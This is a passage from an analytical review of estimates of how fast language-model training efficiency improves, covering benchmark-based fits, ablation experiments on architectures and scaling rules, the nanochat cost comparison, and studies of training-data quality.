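With k known, the formula gives b for every model. If b rises by Δb in a year, k ln F can fall by Δb without changing capability, so a developer can reduce F by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Among the most capable models at each date, excluding those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The efficiency gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the result considerably. The Llama 2 value gives 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 value gives 20x. A lower k also raises the estimate in a second way, since compute then explains less of the improvement and leaves more for b. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tries two other approaches:

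| Approach | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from model families, then the trend in b | 6x | 1x–50x across families |
| Cheapest model in each band of capability | 10x | 2x–400x across bands |
| Regression of capability on compute and date | 20x | 7x–40x (95% interval) |

The 10x figure comes from the fixed-score method and is the median across ten capability bands, each 0.3 units wide. The paper fits a line in each band that has at least three models. The bands overlap, so their estimates partly reuse the same models. The two fastest estimates, 400x and 300x, come from the bands covering 1.2–1.5 and 1.3–1.6 and probably reflect the same few unusual models.

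The regression estimates the effects of compute and release date together. In it, capability rises by 0.37 units a year at fixed compute, which equals a 20x gain only if k is about 0.12. Later models generally also used more compute, so the two effects are hard to separate. Whitfill's objection about selection bias applies here too.

Estimates of k can also be too high. The paper's estimate from all models with known compute, regardless of date, is 0.22, which implies software progress of only 2.7x to 3.5x a year. This k is too high because it includes the effect of better methods in later models. The within-family estimate of 6x avoids this error and is the most credible of the paper's figures, but it depends on just twelve models from one company.

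Much of the difference between the paper's higher estimates and the 3.5x of Whitfill and colleagues comes from the rate of capability improvement used and the years covered. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that time horizons grew 3.3x a year, the average since 2019. The paper's trend of 0.55 units a year, based mostly on models since 2023, corresponds to 7.6x. With that rate and their own value for compute, Whitfill and colleagues would have found software progress of about 22x a year.

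### Scher's estimates of 16x and 60x

The highest widely discussed estimate of the rate of efficiency gains comes from a 2025 analysis by the researcher Aaron Scher, which Epoch AI includes in its survey of the evidence. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. He used models from 2023 to 2025 whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as Confident or Likely, and corrected a few estimates he thought were wrong.

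He set thresholds at every five points of the index. For each one, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. Some of the results were:

| Index score of at least | Record-setting models | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16x |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210x |
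| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17x |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2x |

Across all twelve thresholds with enough data, the median gain is 16x a year. The 60x figure is a weighted average of the slopes on the logarithmic scale, which comes to 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57x. Scher chose the weights himself, mostly favouring thresholds with more data and giving no weight to thresholds of 50 or higher.

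Most of the gap between 16x and 60x comes from the 30,000x at a score of 45. Without that threshold, the same weights give about 25x. The median is the better summary because one extreme slope can hardly change it.

A critic objected that two early models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the results. Meta and xAI were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so almost any later model would look like a large improvement on these two. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted that they were not the main cause, though he still thought progress in catching up with Grok or Llama should be reported separately from progress in catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

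Gaps in the data can also make a line start too high. The dataset has few models from before 2023, so GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models had probably reached the lowest of these earlier and with less compute. OpenAI's o1 is missing because there is no reliable estimate of its compute. It would have reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, plausibly with less compute. Including more compute estimates for closed models might not help, because those that Epoch AI infers from benchmark scores already assume a level of efficiency.

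### Whether newer models only look more efficient

The critic had three more reasons to think that the method overestimates progress. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. Test questions also end up in training data over time, which gives later models an advantage. And later models are more likely to have had reasoning training, which lets them make up for less training compute by using more compute to answer.

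Scher accepted the first two as important limitations. His index may add to the problem because it includes many recent tests of agentic work, such as using software tools, that developers of older models had no reason to train for. He has defended the index by arguing that such tests measure what people now want from a model.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers some evidence on targeted training by comparing models' capabilities on benchmarks that leading developers report with their capabilities on benchmarks they don't. Models did 0.12 units better on the reported ones, which is worth about a doubling of compute, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. If targeting gave newer models the equivalent of one doubling of compute over two years, it would inflate the yearly gain by a factor of 1.4, which is too little to explain the difference between 16x and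 3x. But the test does not show how the effect has changed over time, and it can't detect a narrow skill that raises scores on all benchmarks without helping much in real use.

The disagreement over reasoning is partly about what should count as progress. Scher compared reasoning training to the transformer, which everyone counts as an advance in methods. He acknowledged that reasoning training shifts some of the cost from training to use, but thought this unimportant for the dangerous uses that concern him, because running a model for them usually costs little. The critic replied that the cost of running the model does matter for the most demanding useful tasks today.

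Scher estimates that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23, about one-eleventh as much, and did better on most tests when allowed to reason. This is equivalent to a 47x gain in training efficiency per year. But the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, seven times as many as the older one, and at market prices its answers cost roughly $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model's.

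Reasoning can't explain the whole gain in this case, because the newer model already performed about as well as the older one before post-training, with far less compute. Its answers were longer but took less arithmetic in total, because it has only about 3 billion active parameters compared with 72 billion. Their higher price reflects what providers charge per token more than the number of operations.

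Scher's and his critic's predictions are closer than their arguments suggest. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with a twentieth of that compute. The critic predicted about a thirteenth, though he expected such a figure to overstate true progress. Overall, Scher estimates that the compute needed to catch up falls 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

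### Why small samples give absurd rates

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, and about a month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed similarly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* supposes that GPT-5 used around a fifth as much training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

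The two companies had different methods and made different choices. xAI used an unusually large amount of compute, while OpenAI, in Epoch AI's view, deliberately kept GPT-5's training run small. The formula for g treats this difference between companies as a change over time, even though OpenAI didn't discover methods in that month that made training five times more efficient.

The formula also magnifies errors when the time between models is short. If one of the two compute estimates is wrong by a factor of three, the yearly gain is wrong by a factor of 1.7 when the models are two years apart, but by a factor of more than 500,000 (3^12) when they are a month apart. This is a large part of why Scher's figure for the threshold of 45 is so high. The line for that threshold covers less than seven months. It starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold a week later with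 about a tenth of the compute.

A longer line can still depend on a single model. Scher repeated his fits, leaving out one record-setting model each time. At the threshold of 10, where only three models had set records, the result ranged from 1.2x to 10,000,000x a year, depending on which model he left out.

Methods that account for compute are less fragile, but their results also depend on which models are compared. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, capability rose by 0.91 units and training compute rose about 24-fold. At k = 0.168, the extra compute explains 0.53 units, and the rest implies software progress of 2.6x a year. The same calculation from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, gives 7x a year. Replacing Grok 4 with a model released one month later by another company therefore changes the estimate by more than a factor of two.

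### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Scher's estimate and the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measure partly different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. It determines how soon smaller companies, or people with harmful aims, can train a model as good as today's best. Progress at the frontier is the amount by which better methods raise the highest capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. It is the relevant rate for forecasting how capable the leading models will be.

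Catching up is probably easier than reaching a score first, because the first developer has shown that the goal is reachable and has often revealed something about how. Later developers can also train on the first model's outputs (distillation). Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that its compute totals leave out the compute used to generate such data, so they understate what the later model required. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main analysis for this reason. Its estimate barely changes when they are included, from 6x to 5x a year, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so both versions probably contain some distilled models. Scher includes distilled models because using an existing model is a normal way to catch up.

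Progress in methods is harder to observe at the frontier because nobody trains a huge model with outdated methods for comparison. We can estimate it indirectly from the index. At k = 0.168, an improvement of 0.55 units a year requires effective compute to grow 26x a year. If the training compute of the best models grew 5x a year, better methods contributed the remaining 5x. If training compute only doubled each year, they contributed 13x. The second case may be closer to the truth for 2023 to 2025, when most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

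The rate of software progress may also have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The trend rose from 0.35 to 0.69 a year in the units of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If training compute grew 5x a year throughout, software progress rose from 1.6x to 12x a year. This would help explain why studies of data up to 2023 found about 3x a year and later ones found more. The speed-up is uncertain, because the paper's test detected acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The new trend also coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, for which a k measured on the Llama families may be wrong.

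In February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10x a year (80% interval 2x to 50x) for Epoch AI. This is higher than the 6x in his own paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, mainly because existing estimates don't fully capture post-training. He lowered his guess only slightly to account for training that targets benchmarks, because models also improve at other tasks.

The guess is hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models seems to have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at 10x a year its methods would be about a million times more efficient. Ho finds it implausible that better algorithms alone could produce a gain that large. He thinks much of the difference comes from better training data and a few changes in method whose benefits grow with the amount of compute.

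## Experiments on architectures and training methods

Experiments can test whether better algorithms explain gains as large as the statistical studies suggest. In an ablation, a researcher replaces one component of a model with an older one, retrains the model and compares the compute each version needs to reach the same loss. The ratio between the two amounts is the newer component's efficiency gain. The selection bias that Whitfill describes can't arise, because the researcher sets both the method and the compute. But every run costs money, so researchers use small models.

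### Single changes

Gundlach and colleagues (revised 2026) started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, one such run takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, which an H100 at its 16-bit peak could perform in under two seconds. They compared the compute that different versions of the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved. That loss is equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

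| Older component | Newer component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after each layer | Normalisation before each layer | 1.87x |
| SGD optimiser | AdamW optimiser | 1.67x |
| Sinusoidal positional encoding | Rotary positional encoding | 1.44x |
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17x |
| Layer normalisation | RMSNorm, a simpler form | 1.09x |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05x |

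Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. The SGD optimiser uses one step size for all parameters, while AdamW adapts the step size to each parameter. Positional encoding gives the model the order of the tokens, and rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. The activation function is a nonlinear function that each layer applies to its values. Without it, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can.

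In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) derived similar figures from the papers that introduced such components, including 1.7x for rotary encoding. The two studies give different figures for mixture of experts, which neither tested. Gundlach and colleagues take 2x from published comparisons, while Sanderson and colleagues give 7–11x. The 11x is how many times more chip-hours Llama 3.1 405B took to train than DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 also used a different form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, so the 11x can't be the gain from mixture of experts alone.

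### Combined gains

If improvements worked independently, their gains would multiply. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with the older activation, normalisation, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55x more efficient, but they measured 1.33x. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the previously dominant design for language modelling, and measured a 7.9x gain where multiplication predicts 21.7x. Their explanation is that an old part may work worse in a new system than it did in the old one, in which case an ablation exaggerates what the newer part contributed.

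Part of the shortfall seems to come from how Gundlach and colleagues measured it. The combined figures come from curves fitted to runs of many sizes, while the gains from single changes come from individual runs. When they use individual runs for both, the modern Transformer's advantage over the Retro version is 2.7x, much closer to the predicted 3.55x.

The experiments of Sanderson and colleagues also suggest that the overlap is modest. They trained versions of nanoGPT, a small open copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, at two sizes:

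| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary positional encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

Multiplying the first three gains gives 3.65x for the small model and 1.92x for the larger one, slightly above the measured 3.48x and 1.80x.

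FlashAttention arranges the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data to and from memory. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes but did not reduce the FLOP needed. It therefore raises utilisation but is not an efficiency gain in the sense used here.

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three changes compute-independent, meaning they help at every scale, and the last two compute-dependent, meaning they help mainly at large scale. Their results support this only weakly. The combined gain from the first three fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. The last two never showed a gain, but their figures for the larger model are doubtful because both reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give at least 1x. All runs stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas full training takes about 600,000, so some of the differences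 may reflect only how fast a model learns at the start.

### Why a gain can grow with compute

An LSTM carries forward only a fixed-size summary of the text it has read, while a Transformer can process a whole training text in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

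A hypothetical example shows why the gap widens. Suppose two methods start from the same point, but the old one needs a thousandfold increase in compute each time it halves the remaining loss (the part above the floor E), while the new one needs a hundredfold increase.

| Remaining loss | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1x |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 100 | 10x |
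| 1/4 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100x |
| 1/8 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000x |

The methods are the same in every row, but the gain grows without limit as the target gets harder. In general, if the old method's loss is E + P/C^p and the new one's is E + Q/C^q, setting the two equal gives the gain as a function of the old method's compute C:

f(C) = (P/Q)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows with compute. In the example, p is about 0.10 and q is about 0.15, so the gain is the cube root of C.

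Gundlach and colleagues fitted a scaling exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The efficiency gain from switching to the Transformer therefore grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. The Retro Transformer's exponent is 0.089, close to the modern one's, and changing the optimiser had little effect on the exponent. Of the changes they tested at several sizes, only the switch from LSTM to Transformer produced a gain that clearly depended on scale.

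Earlier evidence on scaling exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for Transformers, and other studies that found the architecture or optimiser barely changed the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from the switch to the Transformer at about 77x at the compute levels of 2017, which already exceed those in their experiments. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 20–50x from the paper that introduced the Transformer. The upper end comes from comparing a single Transformer with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged, so it overstates the gain from the architecture. Ho and colleagues estimated 7.2x in the first version of their paper, with a 95% interval from 3.3x to 45.7x, and 9.6x in the published version, not the 60x that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to them.

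### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The other scale-dependent change Gundlach and colleagues identify is the switch from the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who put most extra compute into parameters, to that of Hoffmann and colleagues, who divide it about equally between parameters and data. They write the older rule as

N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

At about 10^19 FLOP, the older rule gives 23 tokens per parameter, close to the newer rule's 20. At 10^24 FLOP, the older rule gives 1.2 trillion parameters and only 0.14 trillion tokens, while the newer rule gives 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. A developer who followed the older rule would therefore have wasted no compute at first, but would have wasted more as budgets grew.

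To calculate the gain, Gundlach and colleagues put the older rule's N and D into the Chinchilla scaling law and find how little compute the best split would need for the same loss. They use the law's original constants, which came from a faulty fit. The corrected constants give smaller gains:

| Training compute | Gain with the original constants | Gain with the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
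| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4x | 2.2x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18x | 8x |

The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule before 2022 and the newer one afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that, for many models, nobody outside the company knows whether this is true.

### The extrapolated total

Gundlach and colleagues then combine all the changes and extend the curves to the compute used by notable models in 2023. The total efficiency gain over an LSTM is 3,360x. The switch to Transformers contributes 352x and the switch to Chinchilla scaling 3.7x. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes mostly from mixture of experts, which contributes 2x. The gains from Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, which depend on scale, account for 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings in efficiency, or 88%.

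Gundlach and colleagues' total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000x. Gundlach and colleagues left out tokenisers (the software that splits text into tokens) and better data because the published estimates are very uncertain. Those estimates are 1.68x for tokenisers and at most 3x for better data, so together they could account for most of the difference.

The study's weak point is its extrapolation. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, or about 2 × 10^17 FLOP of training compute. In the study's formula, a 3.7x gain from Chinchilla scaling corresponds to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. That is still less than a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4, because the study follows the trend for notable models in general, not the largest ones.

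A small error in the slope matters a great deal over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25% while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total efficiency gain then ranged from 485x to 35,860x. This equals 1.8x to 2.6x a year over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, so the annual rate is less sensitive to the slope than the total is.

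Here too, the efficiency gain depends on which model's compute is held fixed. On the published fits, a modern Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP using 340 times less compute, while an LSTM would need 3,200 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP.

Extended to 10^22 FLOP, the Transformer curve predicts a loss of about 2.7, whereas the corrected Chinchilla formula, which was fitted to larger models, gives about 2.1. At 10^17 FLOP, the curve's prediction is lower than the formula's, by less than 0.2. Differences in data, tokenisers and text length prevent an exact comparison, but the disagreement suggests that a slope measured on tiny models doesn't hold at larger scale. A steeper Transformer curve would raise the total unless the LSTM curve also steepens, and there is too little published work on LSTM scaling to tell whether it does.

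The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because its training passed learning signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could use all 128 tokens of each text. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found that a second LSTM layer made the results worse, but they accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers have also spent far more time learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs.

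The first version of the paper gave larger totals, 6,930x by 2023 and 21,400x by 2025. The second figure is better known because it is so close to 22,000x, but it covers two more years of compute growth. The revision, which includes larger LSTMs, roughly halves the total for 2023. Anson Ho of Epoch AI called the extrapolation in the first version heroic and asked for similar experiments at larger scale. He still thinks scale dependence explains an important part of the measured progress in software.

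### Progress relative to which baseline?

When an algorithm's efficiency gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer design every year, increasing compute at the historical rate of about 4x a year. The efficiency gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, so a gain that starts at 100x would reach 163x after one year and 266x after two. The gain over a dense Transformer stays at 2x, so progress against that baseline is 0%.

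Their fitted exponents roughly reproduce the 63%. With compute growing 4.1x a year, the exponents give 48% if the LSTM's compute follows that trend and 73% if the Transformer's does.

Both baselines are valid, but for different purposes. The LSTM baseline shows how much more compute a developer would need today without the Transformer. That comparison gives no reason to expect next year's methods to be better than this year's, since the developer in the example never changes anything. The relevant baseline for forecasting the effect of new ideas is the best current method.

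This complicates the statistical studies, which assume that methods improve steadily with time. If the gain from better methods depends on compute, and compute also rises with time, a fit can wrongly attribute gains from larger training runs to the passage of time. Date and compute are strongly but not perfectly correlated, so some of the progress the studies find at equal compute is probably real.

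### nanochat and Amodei's estimate

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, avoids the extrapolation by checking progress on a finished model. It uses nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By Karpathy's figures, training GPT-2 in 2019 took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000, while training nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5x a year.

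That figure combines several kinds of progress, and Byrnes suggests how it might divide:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better architectures and training methods | 5x |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5x |
| Better data | 8x |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly rise in FLOP per dollar. The other figures are guesses he chose to fit his reading of the evidence. Excluding hardware prices, the gain is 100x, or 1.9x a year. Better architectures and training methods alone account for 1.26x a year.

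The chip-hours give a partial check on this division. A TPU v3 chip has a peak of about 123 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so GPT-2's 5,376 chip-hours could have yielded at most 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The 24 H100-hours for nanochat could have yielded at most 8.5 × 10^19, which is 28 times less. To explain the 600x, chip time would have to be 21 times cheaper per operation, a much larger drop than the hardware trend. This may be because Google rented out the TPU v3 in boards of four chips, and the $8 an hour in Karpathy's calculation may be the price of a board. If the chip count is right, everything except hardware prices contributed 28x, or 1.6x a year.

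Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a higher estimate in a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes. He guessed that efficiency improves by about 4x a year, and wrote that leading companies regularly find changes that improve it by 1.2x, sometimes by 2x and occasionally by 10x.

Byrnes doubts this. Seven years at 4x a year would be a gain of 16,000x. He takes Amodei to mean at least 3,000x, and even that seems to him far too much for designs that have changed so little. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because they are harder to coordinate, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might count their work as a 1.5x improvement in algorithms. But an outsider who multiplies that by the growth in chips counts the same operations twice, since utilisation has only returned to its old level.

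The two views are closer than they appear. Amodei gave 4x as the rate for 2025 and thought progress had sped up since an earlier estimate of 1.68x a year, so his guess need not apply to all seven years. He also complained that the earlier estimate left out hardware, which suggests that his own may include it. If so, it should be compared with the 2.5x a year by which nanochat's cost fell, which also includes hardware gains. Amodei can see unpublished results, whereas Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model. But Amodei's guess is poor evidence for the rate of efficiency gains in FLOP, because he doesn't specify what it counts.

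### If training compute stopped growing

By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, measured progress would slow sharply if training compute stopped growing. The gain from the Transformer would stop increasing, and only new ideas could add to the total. The changes they count from 2017 to 2023, excluding the two that depend on scale, together give a gain of 2.6x, or about 17% a year. Byrnes's estimate for architectures and training methods since 2018, excluding the Transformer, is higher but still only about 30% a year.

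Neither figure is a forecast for AI as a whole, because both leave out post-training and most of the effect of data. Epoch AI notes that models kept improving in a recent year when training compute hardly grew. A new scale-dependent method could also produce a large gain immediately. Based on the fits above, if developers had been stuck at 10^22 FLOP with LSTMs, the invention of the Transformer would have given them a gain of several hundredfold without further growth in compute.

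Whether researchers would still find such methods depends on how much compute they have for experiments, which is separate from the size of the final run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and the RMSNorm experiments used 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible compute, mostly because they perform the same mathematics faster and don't need a full training run to show that they work, though some still need many chips for a short test.

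About half of the innovations Barnett studied used no more compute than the training of GPT-2, and about half used hardware no faster than eight H100s. Under limits set at those levels, more than half might still have been developed, since researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones earlier.

The count also excludes failed attempts and later tests at scale, because it covers only published successes. Tests at scale can be decisive because, as Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer limited to small experiments would struggle to tell these innovations from one as important as the Transformer, whose advantage was also modest on small models.

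Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers the opposite case, restrictions on algorithmic research but not on compute. It treats scale dependence as moderate evidence that such restrictions would fail, which makes sense if known methods keep yielding larger gains as training runs grow. It also reports weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future rates.

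The experiments are using more compute. Barnett finds that among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew 2.5x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 3.4x. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. An experiment of that size would use a thousandth of the compute of a 10^27 FLOP training run, so a leading developer whose total compute stopped growing could still run many of them, while most university groups could not.

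## Evidence on better training data

Apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, changes to architectures and training methods seem to have raised efficiency by only about 17–30% a year. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Forecasters usually measure the growth in compute and attribute any remaining gains to algorithms. Millidge wants them to count data as a separate input.

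### Why data might explain most of the progress

Millidge's main reason is that little else has changed. He judges that Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 (2023), yet performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages, whereas Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He also points to how much AI companies spend on data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion a year, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers.

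The Qwen comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better data, because Qwen3's dataset was also larger and so required more training compute. Millidge says he is arguing from experience and offers no detailed evidence. He does count reinforcement learning for reasoning as a major algorithmic advance, though one that depends on good data.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, adds an indirect argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Outsiders can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't see its architecture or training settings. If architecture and training settings drove most progress, Patel reasons, catching up would be harder. This argument is suggestive at best, since researchers also spread methods by publishing them and moving between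 companies.

The measured benefit of better training data depends on how one measures performance. Training on text that resembles exam questions can raise exam scores without making a model better at predicting ordinary web pages. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, likewise expects better data to improve benchmark scores more than perplexity. Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000x comes from perplexity on fixed texts, so it probably misses much of the gain that Millidge has in mind. Gundlach and colleagues therefore don't refute Millidge by explaining most of the 22,000x without better data. Benchmark studies include the gain from better data, which may be one reason they find faster progress.

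Millidge proposed training an old and a new architecture on both an old and a new dataset, with the same compute, to see where the improvement comes from.

### Yearly recipes crossed with yearly corpora

In September 2026, Patel and Jerry Han published a larger version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an open model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public corpus, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. A recipe covers the architecture, optimiser, starting values and learning-rate schedule. OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. UltraFineWeb draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick text that should improve a model.

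Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus once, with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP each. To plot scores against compute, they used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with at least three runs per point. At each budget they varied the model size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Every model used the same tokeniser and was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, rather than by their loss on one fixed text, which would have favoured whichever corpus resembled it.

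They then asked how much less compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to match the score of the older one at 10^19 FLOP.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both together | about 15x | 1.57x |

Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models. Counted in doublings, the split is more even, with 3.6 from data and 1.9 from recipes, or about two thirds and one third.

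The last row compounds their yearly figure for the joint change over six years, since 1.57^6 is about 15. If the two gains multiplied, the total would be 12.0 × 3.7, or 44x. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the one-standard-deviation range for the joint rate, 1.49x to 1.65x a year, gives only 11x to 20x in total.

The shortfall can be consistent with another of their results, that adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each corpus explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. Compute gains don't have to multiply when points add, because the compute value of a point depends on how steeply scores rise with compute. Suppose newer data adds 10.8 points, a newer recipe adds 5.7, and both together add 16.5. If every curve rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, these additions are worth 12x, 3.7x and 44x.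 If the curve for the newest combination rises by 14 points instead, cutting its compute 15-fold is enough to lose all 16.5 points.

A steeper curve is only one possible explanation. The newest data and the newest recipe may also provide some of the same benefit, since the remaining 12% of the variation includes interactions as well as noise. The 88% figure also comes from single runs at a smaller budget than the one used for the 12.0x and 3.7x estimates.

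The separate gains fit the earlier evidence fairly well. The recipe gain of 24% a year lies between the estimates of 17% and 30% from the work on architectures. For the nanochat comparison, which covers about the same years, Byrnes had guessed a gain of 8x from data and 5x from architectures and training methods.

It is doubtful whether the same split holds for the largest models. A 10^19 FLOP run uses a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, and at 20 tokens per parameter it needs about 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText can supply. The experiment therefore measures the quality of the data but not the benefit of later corpora being larger. Patel and Han suspect that quality matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare. For a large model, strict filtering could leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times.

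Patel and Han also think that much of the value of newer recipes comes from making large runs possible. Changes that keep training stable, handle long texts or use large clusters well show little benefit in a small run. The recipe gains are also less certain than their error bars indicate, because Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a corpus from 22 sources that include scientific papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Its extra material probably helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and a coding test might have reversed the order. Most of the corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the 12.0x figure leaves out synthetic data and material that companies buy from human experts, which Millidge considers central.

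### DataComp-LM

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared datasets at up to a thousand times more compute. They fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, the largest about 10^22 FLOP, and changed only the data. Starting from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, they removed spam and duplicates, then used a simple classifier to keep the best-scoring 10% of the remaining documents.

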